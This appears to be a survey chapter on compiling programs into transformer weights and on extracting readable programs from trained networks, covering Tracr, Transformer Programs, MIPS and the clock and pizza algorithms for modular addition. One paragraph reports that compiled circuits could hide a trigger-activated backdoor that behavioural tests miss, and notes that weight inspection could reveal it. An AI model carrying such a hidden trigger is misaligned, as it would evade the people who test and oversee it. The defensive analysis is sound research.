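Several groups have put programs into existing language models. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) note that many tasks with RASP programs are rare in ordinary text, so language models have little chance to learn them. They used training to transfer three RASP algorithms into a pretrained model. Afterwards, they could decode the RASP code's variables from part of the residual stream. The model also did better than their baseline on inputs unlike those in training, which suggests that it had learned something closer to the algorithm.

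In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) calculated weights for exact addition, subtraction and multiplication without any training, then added them to two pretrained models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. The circuits handle whole numbers of up to six digits and abstain when a product would be too large. Each model's residual stream originally had 2,560 numbers per token. Sah appended 1,140 more for Granite and 2,555 for Qwen, and kept the arithmetic there to avoid disturbing the features the models had learned.

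The main obstacle was normalisation, which Tracr leaves out. Normalisation multiplies every number in the circuit by an unknown factor that can vary more than 250-fold. Sah's circuits carry a fixed reference number alongside each value. The unknown factor multiplies both, so their ratio doesn't change. An MLP can't divide, but a group of neurons with exponentially spaced scales can approximate the ratio. When the factor changes, different neurons contribute most of the weighted sum, but the sum stays almost the same. A further correction compensates for the effect of the longer vector on the original features.

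In Granite, the first 11 layers read the problem. This is harder than it sounds, because Granite's tokens hold one to three digits each and a number of up to six digits can be split in 51 ways. The next 19 layers calculate, and the last 10 write the answer in the chunks that the model is used to. The circuit then switches off and the language model continues the sentence. Sah tested both models on 1,200 problems:

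| | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the change | 15.7% | 47.3% |
| Correct output while the circuit is active | 99.2% | 100% |
| First number in the model's answer correct | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Nonzero weights in the circuit | 1.33 million | 2.39 million |
| Nonzero circuit weights relative to the original model | 0.036% | 0.057% |

Running the circuit at higher numerical precision raised Granite's score from 99.2 to 100 per cent. The finished text still contained some errors because Granite sometimes added decimal places after the circuit had switched off. If these count as mistakes, its score falls to 90.8 per cent. In a separate comparison, Granite scored 42.2 per cent and Qwen 61.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on 12,800 examples, compared with 96.7 and 99.7 per cent with the circuits. Fine-tuning seems to be a weak baseline here, since the unmodified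 Qwen scored 73.7 per cent on the same problems.

The added circuits did little damage to the models' other abilities. Both models scored slightly higher than before on 4,392 questions testing reasoning and the reading of long texts, and the circuits never switched on in 11,134 texts where they should have stayed inactive. An earlier version for Granite, which wrote its answers one digit at a time, reduced the model's score on 60 school mathematics problems from 68 to 37 per cent. The model got 19 problems wrong that it had previously solved. The circuit had calculated correctly in 18 of them, but the rest of the model misread numbers in the unfamiliar format. Inspecting the circuit alone would not have revealed this failure.

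Sah also warns that an attacker could use the same technique to hide behaviour that a particular input triggers. Behavioural tests could not reliably find it, because the added weights contribute exactly zero until the trigger appears. Inspecting the weights is more likely to reveal it, since the circuits leave signs such as an unusual vector length and isolated blocks of mostly zero weights.

Other projects have added whole processors to language models. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes Qwenputer, which compiles a 32-bit processor into extra layers of Qwen3.5-4B, and QwenPU, which extends that processor. QwenPU can run a tiny story-writing language model as a C program, but the large model must process about 25,000 tokens per character of the story.

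Chawla and Dhiman reduced this to one token per character by compiling a small story-writing network directly. They designed the network so that its arithmetic would survive the transfer. The host model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, uses a number format that is exact for every whole number only up to 256. In the small network, each hidden neuron therefore adds up whole numbers within a limited range and outputs 1 if the sum *z* reaches a threshold *θ*, and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU neurons in the host reproduce this exactly:

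output = ReLU(*z* − *θ* + 1) − ReLU(*z* − *θ*)

If *z* is 5 and *θ* is 3, this gives 3 − 2 = 1. If *z* is 2, both terms are zero.

The compiled part occupies 40 layers before the host's original 24. In the tested runs, it wrote the same characters as a standalone version of the small network. The combined model takes up 18.1 GB, though 0.8 billion parameters at two bytes each would need only about 1.6 GB. The restricted arithmetic may also reduce quality. The small network needs 1.145 bits per character to predict unseen stories, compared with 0.894 for the model that QwenPU runs (lower is better).

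In this case the "source program" is a trained network with 5.7 million nonzero weights. Compilation reproduced its behaviour exactly, but the algorithm is no easier to read from the compiled weights than from the original network, because compiled weights are understandable only if the source program is.

### Decompiling compiled networks

A compiler can also produce training data for a decompiler. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled each with Tracr. They then trained another transformer to translate the weights back into code. The decompiler's design follows a speech-recognition model, which also translates one kind of data into another. Each weight matrix becomes one input token, labelled with its shape, function and place in the network, and the decompiler writes the program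 piece by piece.

On 1,000 new programs, 91 per cent of the decompiler's outputs compiled, 73 per cent behaved the same as the original program, and 26 per cent were identical to the original code. In one case, the decompiler used the absolute value function where the original replaced negative numbers with zero. The input was a count, which is never negative, so both functions gave the same result.

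The test was fairly easy in one respect, because many of the test programs probably compute functions that were already in the decompiler's training data. They came from the same random generator as the training programs, and in a sample of 10,000 programs from the dataset, about 60 per cent gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 inputs. Thurnherr and Riesen point out that their decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles. At that ratio, a decompiler for a large language model would be too large to build. Even the correct programs were not very readable, and a person could need several minutes to work out what 5 to 12 lines of random RASP do.

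### Compiled weights and trained weights

Tracr's most serious limitation is that its weights are very different from trained ones. Thurnherr and Riesen describe the compiled matrices as very sparse, apart from certain structured elements, and trained matrices as dense and unstructured. In a Tracr network, a nonzero weight usually connects one named variable to another, and a selector appears in the attention matrix almost as the programmer wrote it. A decompiler can learn to recognise these patterns, which come from the compiler, but other transformers that run the same algorithm need not have them. Lindner and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream would leave the network's behaviour unchanged but hide the variables from anyone who reads the activations one number at a time.

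Thurnherr and Riesen suggest continuing the decompiler's training on compressed Tracr models, whose matrices are partly learned. One difficulty, suggested by the sorting experiment, is that if compression changes how a network computes, the original program is no longer the right answer for the decompiler to learn.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made test networks more realistic while keeping the algorithm fixed. They trained a new network to follow the structure of a known program. During training, they ran the network on one input and replaced part of its internal activity with activity from another input. They trained the output to change in the same way as the program's output does when the matching variable is swapped. A stricter version of the method also prevents parts outside the intended circuit from affecting the output. The resulting networks kept the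 circuits of the Tracr models they came from, but their weights were more like those of ordinarily trained networks. Gupta and colleagues used them to evaluate existing methods for finding circuits.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used this technique to test whether researchers can tell that two networks run the same algorithm without knowing the algorithm. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list first, and two count. For each program they produced 100 networks with different architectures and weights, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Their method compares the internal representations of groups of networks and gives a score near 1 when it can't distinguish the groups. Networks built from the same program scored high.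 The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

These networks are a harder test than Tracr's, but their programs are known only because the researchers imposed them during training. An ordinary network has no such constraint and may mix several methods, or use one that nobody has thought to write in RASP. A decompiler for ordinary networks therefore can't rely on a compiler's conventions and has to determine which variables the network uses from the network itself.

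## Networks trained so that a program can be read off

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by building the conventions into training, restricting a network in advance so that whatever it learns corresponds to readable code. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) did this for transformers, keeping the layers and the gradual training on examples but allowing only weights that translate directly into a program resembling RASP. They call the resulting networks Transformer Programs.

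### Separate variables and hardened choices

Each head or MLP in a Transformer Program appends its output to the vector as a new variable and leaves the existing variables unchanged, instead of adding the output to a shared residual stream. The vector starts with two variables, the token and its position. Categorical variables have the same layout as in Tracr.

Each head chooses one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and learns a table that pairs every possible query value with exactly one key value. Attention is hard, so the head copies from a single position, which is the nearest one with a matching key, or the first token if no key matches. A second type of head counts matches instead of copying. Each MLP reads only two variables, so a lookup table can list its output for every combination of inputs.

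In one of the test tasks, the input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter. The network has to output the number that followed the same letter earlier, so the answer for "a1b2b2a" is 1. The trained network has two layers with one head each. The head in the first layer copies the previous token, so the position holding "1" also stores "a" in a variable. The head in the second layer takes the current letter, "a", finds the position where that variable is "a", and copies the token there. The program was right on every test input.

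Ordinary training can't make such choices directly. It adjusts each number according to how a small change in it would affect the error, and a small change usually doesn't alter an either-or choice. Friedman and colleagues therefore gave every option a score. At each training step, they added random noise to the scores, divided them by a number called the temperature, and applied softmax to turn them into weights. Suppose two options have noisy scores of 1 and 0.5. At the starting temperature of 3, their weights are 0.54 and 0.46, so the network blends both options. At the final temperature of 0.01, the weights are practically 1 and 0. The noise lets training explore different options, and the falling temperature gradually turns the blends into choices.

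After training, the researchers kept the most likely option for every choice and converted the network into Python. Each head became a function made of "if" statements. The Python code computes the same function as the final network, so its match accuracy is 100 per cent.

### Accurate programs that are still hard to follow

Friedman and colleagues trained Transformer Programs on seven of the tasks that Weiss and colleagues had solved in RASP. The inputs were short, with at most 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and 8 for the rest. The line counts below include basic library functions, and the last column gives the length after unnecessary code was automatically removed.

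| Task | Accuracy (%) | Lines | Lines after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing | 99.79 | 1,893 | 713 |
| Counting each token | 100.0 | 324 | 160 |
| Counting the distinct tokens that share a frequency | 98.40 | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sorting | 99.83 | 1,503 | 635 |
| Listing tokens by frequency | 75.69 | 1,880 | 666 |
| Matching one kind of bracket | 99.30 | 9,975 | 892 |
| Matching two kinds of bracket | 99.09 | 5,406 | 733 |

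Reversal takes three lines of RASP, so these programs are far from the shortest possible. Many also don't implement a single algorithm. A smaller sorting program of about 300 lines, for example, relies on a variety of heuristics. When the program is filling early positions, one head checks whether the input contains a 1, and for later positions it checks for a 4. If there is a 1, the program becomes more likely to output 1 at position one or two. A final set of weights adds up many such clues. A person can follow each clue with an ordinary debugger, but can't easily see why the total is nearly always right.

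Ordinary transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most of the tasks. When Friedman and colleagues increased both the alphabet and the maximum length from 8 to 16, the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the worst case. They used reversal to investigate the cause. A two-layer Transformer Program can reverse strings of any length, but three training runs at the larger size reached only 23 to 24 per cent accuracy. The researchers then set by hand which variables the heads and the MLP read, and trained the rest. Two of three runs reached 99.9 per cent and the other 80.8. When they let training select the MLP's inputs as well, accuracy was still 94 to 95 per cent. When they instead let training select the second-layer head's variables, accuracy fell to between 14 and 20 per cent, because training didn't find the attention pattern the program needed.

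The restrictions also make some programs awkward to express. Because each query value matches only one key value, a head can't easily select all tokens smaller than the current one, which is the first step of the RASP sorting program. Friedman and colleagues tried letting a query value match several key values, but performance was similar and the programs were harder to understand.

They also tested the method on ordinary text. A Transformer Program that labelled names of people, places and organisations in news sentences had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1, against 70.5 for a standard transformer of comparable size. One easily interpreted part of the program made it more likely to label a name as a location if the preceding word was "at" or "In". On four text-classification tasks, the Transformer Program's accuracy was within three points of the standard transformer's.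 But on three of them, a simple model that ignores word order came within about one point of the Transformer Program, so these tasks hardly test whether the method can learn complex programs.

### Adaptive Transformer Programs

In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) tried to improve training and widen the range of programs. Softmax never gives an option a weight of exactly zero, so they gradually replaced it with sparsemax, which can. For two options with scaled scores of 2 and 0.5, softmax gives weights of 0.82 and 0.18, while sparsemax gives 1 and 0. They also let heads blend exact matching with graded similarity scores, and gave the counting heads information about position.

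The programs became shorter on all eight tasks in Lai-Dang and colleagues' main comparison. For listing tokens by frequency, accuracy rose from 76.44 to 80.80 per cent and the length fell from 1,334 to 894 lines. The largest gain in accuracy, from 66.78 to 91.81 per cent, was on counting the distinct tokens that share a frequency. However, the original Transformer Program scored 98.40 per cent on that task, so much of the gain may come from a weak rerun of the older method. The line counts aren't comparable between the two papers, because Lai-Dang and colleagues count only active rules and operations.

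Larger inputs remained difficult. Accuracy on reversal was 99.99 per cent when the alphabet size and maximum length were both 8, but 59.35 per cent when both were 16. It is also unclear whether the code reproduces the network exactly, because the network uses blended attention and the paper's sample programs contain the exact-matching rules but not the similarity scores or the number that sets the blend.

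### MIPS and recurrent networks

*Opening the AI black box* introduced a method called MIPS in 2024. It restricts the network less but works on a simpler architecture, the recurrent network, which carries a vector called the hidden state from each input item to the next. For each task, MIPS searches for the smallest recurrent network that learns the task perfectly. It then changes the coordinates of the hidden state to simplify the weights without changing what the network does.

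Next, MIPS looks for discrete values in the hidden states. Suppose a one-number state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so each value equals 1.5 times a whole number, plus 0.2. MIPS replaces the values with those whole numbers, which are 1, 2, 4 and 5. In other networks the states form clusters that represent bits, with four clusters for two bits. The network is now a finite-state machine, with a table that gives the next state and the output for every state and input.

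The last step uses symbolic regression to replace the table with formulas. Symbolic regression searches for the formula itself, whereas ordinary regression only fits the coefficients of a formula that a person has chosen. If the table describes a linear function of whole numbers, MIPS fits the coefficients and rounds them. Otherwise it goes through all formulas of up to six symbols, built from operations such as addition, absolute value and remainder, until one fits 100 data points. For functions of bits, it generates several correct logical formulas and keeps the shortest.

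For adding two binary numbers, MIPS recovered the method that children learn for decimal addition. With clearer variable names, the loop is:

```
for each pair of bits s, t:
    output = s xor t xor carry
    carry  = (s + t + carry > 1)
```

The researchers translated this program by hand into Dafny, a language for verified software, and proved that it adds every pair of ten-bit numbers correctly. Other programs are correct but have odd details left over from training. To add the last two numbers, one program stores the previous number *p* as 99 − *p*. It then computes *x* − (99 − *p*) + 99, which equals *x* + *p*.

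MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had excluded every task that the networks failed to learn, so the 30 failures all occurred during extraction. In some, noise put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fitted it exactly. In others, such as finding which of two numbers has been more frequent so far, the network stored information as a continuous quantity instead of a finite set of states.

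The researchers gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, which was OpenAI's newest model in January 2024. It solved 30 but failed 13 that MIPS solved. The comparison is now only of historical interest, and the conditions were unequal. GPT-4 Turbo saw two lists of ten elements and had three attempts at each task, while the recurrent networks trained for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples.

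### The Discrete Transformer

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, brought symbolic regression to transformers. Their Discrete Transformer takes its separate variables and hardened choices from Transformer Programs, and its transition to sparsemax from Lai-Dang and colleagues. Each variable is a single real number. Each attention head copies one number from one position. The MLPs do the arithmetic, and each is a small network that normally takes two numbers and outputs one. The final answer is a weighted sum of all the variables.

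To find out what a head does, Zhang and colleagues test hypotheses about where it attends. A head has a "fixed offset" if most of its attention goes the same number of positions back, whatever the current position. It has a "windowed extremum" if it consistently picks the largest or smallest value among the last few positions. A head matches a pattern if the pattern accounts for enough of its behaviour. Some heads match neither pattern, but they found that these heads have no real influence on the answers.

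PySR, a symbolic regression program, searches for a formula that is both simple and accurate on each MLP's recorded inputs and outputs. It keeps a population of candidate formulas and repeatedly modifies the better ones. The search is manageable because each MLP has few inputs.

Assembly starts at the final weighted sum. The method drops variables whose weights are close to zero and replaces each remaining variable with the head or formula that produced it. It continues backward until only the original inputs are left. Algebra software then simplifies the result.

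For the task of deciding whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, two heads learned to copy the previous bit. If *x* is the current bit and *y* the previous one, the extracted program amounts to:

```
m      = 3.57 * (x - 0.41) * (y - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56 * m + 0.17 * x + 0.17 * y
```

Multiplying this out gives approximately *x* + *y* − 2*xy*. The table compares both versions on all four inputs.

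| *x* | *y* | *x* + *y* | 2*xy* | *x* + *y* − 2*xy* | Output of the extracted program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.01 |

The small errors arise because the published coefficients have only two decimal places. Checking all four possible inputs proves that the simplified formula is correct, but only for bits. If *x* is 2 and *y* is 1, it gives −1.

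### What the scores leave out

Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on 24 tasks with whole-number answers, after rounding each output to the nearest whole number. Their table also gives results for MIPS:

| Task | Discrete Transformer | MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a binary number by 3 | 0.67 | Not solved |
| Simulating motion in a magnetic field | 0.02 | Not solved |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 0.98 | Not solved |
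| Adding binary numbers | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The other 20 tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average and a damped oscillator. MIPS can't do these because it needs a finite set of states.

Most of the tasks came from the MIPS benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues left out benchmark tasks whose true rules their formula search couldn't express, such as checking whether a string of bits is a palindrome. The success rate therefore applies to tasks chosen to suit the method.

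A perfect score can also hide an unhelpful program. One task is to keep a running total modulo 3, which means the remainder after division by 3. MIPS found the obvious program, "add the new number and take the remainder". Zhang and colleagues' search had no remainder operation. If *s* is the old remainder plus the new number, their program simplifies to roughly:

output = 0.90 + 0.155*s* − 0.66/(*s* + 0.59) − 0.56/(*s* − 2.53)

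If every new number is 0, 1 or 2, the only possible values of *s* are 0 to 4, and for these the formula rounds to 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1, the correct remainders. For *s* = 5, it gives about 1.3, but the correct remainder is 2. The formula is a curve through five points, and a reader could easily miss its connection to remainders.

Some programs also depend on the length of the training lists. On tasks with a running answer, the network receives the ten inputs followed by its earlier answers. The extracted program for a running sum adds the latest answer to the number nine positions earlier. That number is always the next one to add when there are ten inputs, but it would be the wrong one with twenty, so the program is not a general algorithm for running sums.

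On the tasks with the lowest scores, the networks hadn't learned the task, and the extracted programs accurately reproduced their errors. For division by 3, the program's typical error was 0.47, which matches the error implied by the network's training loss. For the magnetic field task, both figures are 10.6. Tighter constraints make a network easier to read but can also make it harder to train. The less restricted recurrent networks in the MIPS study learned both tasks perfectly, but MIPS couldn't turn them into code.

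### How the constraints shape the program

The Discrete Transformer is readable because each part can do so little. A head can only copy one number, so combining information from many positions may require more layers as the input gets longer. A two-layer network with MLPs limited to two inputs could compute the parity of three bits in two steps, but training didn't find that solution. The typical error was 0.47, hardly better than the 0.5 from always answering one half. With three-input MLPs, the error was almost zero. Allowing more inputs did not help on every task, partly because the formula search then has more possibilities to consider.

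Larger networks also produced longer programs. A network with four layers, each with four heads and four MLPs, produced a 78-line program for adding the last two numbers, and many of the lines were redundant. Zhang and colleagues reduced it to 22 lines by adding a penalty on the final weights during training.

The tests for attention recognise only patterns listed in advance. Extracting a program that looks up a value by its key required adding a new pattern. Extracting one that averages all the numbers so far required abandoning hard attention and treating averaging as a separate operation. These were small additions for known tasks, but a researcher who doesn't know the algorithm can't tell which patterns to add.

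Two further experiments show how strongly the architecture determines which program training finds. To output the larger of the last two numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally used an MLP to compute *y* + ReLU(*x* − *y*), where *y* is the previous number. When the researchers removed the MLPs, a head learned to pick the larger number directly. In a simulation of a spring, the network normally calculated each position from the two before it:

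*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ − *y*ₜ₋₂ + *x*ₜ

When they hid those two positions, it learned an equivalent rule that uses the position three steps back:

*y*ₜ = −*y*ₜ₋₃ + *x*ₜ + *x*ₜ₋₁

This control is useful to a scientist who wants a law in a particular form, but it also makes the extracted program weak evidence about how a differently built network would solve the same task. Gradient training can find readable programs when the architecture allows little else, but ordinary transformers have no such limits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025) studies a milder restriction on language models, keeping most weights at zero.

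## Modular addition, reverse-engineered by hand

An ordinary transformer can learn a clean algorithm without a compiler writing it into the weights or a restricted architecture steering training towards it. In the best-studied example, Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out by hand how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023).

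Addition modulo *p* keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by *p*, as on a 12-hour clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons to add modulo 113. Its input is three tokens, the two numbers and an equals sign, and it gives its answer at the equals sign. Each number from 0 to 112 is a separate token with its own learned vector, so the untrained network has no information about which number is larger or which comes next. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

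### Grokking

The network quickly got every training sum right, but its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, that accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers use the term "grokking" for this late jump from memorising to generalising. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers trained on several algorithmic tasks. Memorised answers are no help with unseen sums, so the final weights had to contain some general method.

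### Addition as rotation

The numbers 0 to *p* − 1 can be placed around a circle. At frequency *k*, each number is *k*/*p* of a full turn past the one before, so the number *a* sits at the angle 2π*ka*/*p*. Adding two numbers modulo *p* then amounts to adding their angles, because full turns don't change a position on the circle, just as multiples of *p* don't change the remainder. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, five sevenths of a turn plus four sevenths is one full turn and two sevenths, so the answer is 2.

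The network's embedding table holds the cosine and sine of each number's angle. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/*p*, the attention layer and the MLP combine these by two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The network then has to score every candidate answer *c*. A third identity gives a score that is highest for the right one:

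cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

For each *c*, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers, so the network can store them in its last matrices and needs no further nonlinear step. The final score adds up the results for several frequencies:

score(*c*) = sum over *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

The table works this out for 5 + 4 modulo 7 with frequencies 1, 2 and 3.

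| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

When *p* is prime, a single frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, because the cosine reaches 1 only when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of *p*. But the margin can be tiny. With *p* = 113, the best wrong answers score 0.998. A wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at another, so adding frequencies widens the gap. The network Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about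 2.6.

### Evidence from the weights and from ablations

The first clue was that the network's internal numbers rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embedding table, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and later parts of the network used only five of them.

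They then checked the individual steps. The matrix that turns MLP neurons into scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the MLP's output was roughly 44.6 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*). These coefficients have opposite signs and nearly equal sizes, as the identity requires. In each of the ten directions, the predicted wave explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in the MLP's output.

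Ablations tested whether the network depends on these waves. The loss in the table measures how little probability the network gives to the right answers, so lower is better.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple one-frequency formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
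| Replace the scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP's output | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than random guessing, which would give a loss of about 4.7. Keeping only those directions slightly improves its performance, which suggests that the rest is mostly noise left over from training. Although the formula computes modular addition exactly, it only approximates what the network does. It explains 95 per cent of the variance in the scores, and 79 of the 512 neurons don't fit a single frequency well.

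### What happens before the jump

Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they defined two measures to look for it in earlier versions of the same network. "Restricted loss" is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the scores, and it falls as the general method develops. "Excluded loss" is the loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

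Training had three phases. In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums without using the five frequencies. It then built the algorithm until about pass 9,400. During this phase, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. Test performance jumped only in the third phase, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the memorised answers disappeared from the weights.

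The likely cause is weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than a memorised table, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks did not grok. Barez and colleagues describe a related account by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one. This account correctly predicted two new effects. A network that has grokked can go back to memorising if training continues on too little data, and a network trained on an intermediate amount of data can jump late to only partial accuracy.

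These measures can't serve as an early warning, because they depend on frequencies known only after training. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come, that the measures are specific to this task, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains why training produces waves. If *a* stays fixed, the answer is always *b* shifted by *a* places around the circle, and waves are the patterns that keep their shape under every such shift. The paper shows that, in a two-layer network without attention that starts from small weights, each frequency therefore grows almost independently of the others. Within a neuron, the fastest-growing frequency comes to dominate. Neurons that grow too slowly to overcome weight decay shrink to nothing.

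In these experiments, a tenth of the training answers were random. Without weight decay, the network learned all the training answers but got every test sum wrong. With a weight decay coefficient of 0.0001, it learned both the random answers and the general rule. At 0.0005 it kept the rule and forgot the random answers, and at 0.001 it failed to learn.

### The pizza algorithm

The clock algorithm, as other researchers soon named it, has to multiply a number that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Attention offers a way to do this, because a head multiplies values by attention weights, and both can depend on the input. To see what happens without input-dependent attention weights, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two transformers to add modulo 59, an ordinary one and one whose heads always attended equally to every position. Both learned the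 task and placed the numbers on circles.

The network with equal attention can only average the two points on a circle. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the summed angle, so the network has to decide which of several lines the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. Doubling the half angle takes only absolute values, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is approximately cos 2*t*, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The resulting scores have an extra factor:

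score(*c*) = sum over *k* of |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

The pizza algorithm still gives the right answer the highest score, but the lead depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 1 + 1 equal 2. The clock algorithm gives that answer a score of 3 in both cases, while the pizza algorithm gives it 3 for 1 + 1 but only 1.75 for 5 + 4. The pizza algorithm has most trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle, because their midpoint doesn't identify their sum. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums differ. A network can compensate by using several circles. The equal-attention network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with only one circle left in its embeddings, and 91.4 per cent with three.

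Zhong and colleagues introduced two measures to distinguish the algorithms. "Gradient symmetricity" compares the effect on a score of slightly changing the vector for *a* with the effect of making the same change to the vector for *b*. The effects match if the network uses only the average of the two vectors. "Distance irrelevance" is low when the score of the right answer depends mainly on the difference between *a* and *b*, and high otherwise.

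| | Equal attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

They also isolated single circles in the equal-attention network and compared its scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula about 75 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues mixed equal and learned attention in different proportions and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention increased. In wider networks, the switch happened at a higher share. But most of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the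 numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later study.

### The dispute over shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, in which every element can be undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group, because one shuffle followed by another is again a shuffle, though the order matters, unlike in addition. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that small networks learn the same algorithm for every finite group and that the clock algorithm is a special case of it.

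Their algorithm uses representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination. The network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for a candidate *c*. The score for *c* is the trace of the final product (the sum of its diagonal entries). If *c* is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a plane, and the trace is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), twice the clock score.

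Chughtai and colleagues tested this on networks with one hidden layer that combined shuffles of five items. In the network they studied most closely, the scores predicted from just two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the real scores. Keeping only the predicted part of the scores reduced the test loss by 70 per cent. The embedding tables used 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, exactly the number the two representations require. They also reported finding the product matrices in the hidden layer's activations. Networks from different training runs used different representations, so they concluded that networks learn solutions from the same family but not always the same solution.

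Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup but found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the simplest case, where each "matrix" is just 1 or −1. Instead, almost every neuron checked a simple fact about the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves the item in position 5 to position 1.

That happens if the first shuffle moves position 5 to some middle position and the second moves that same middle position to position 1. In their example, the neuron adds one number for each shuffle:

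| Middle position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the first shuffle moves position 5 there | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| If the second shuffle moves it from there to position 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

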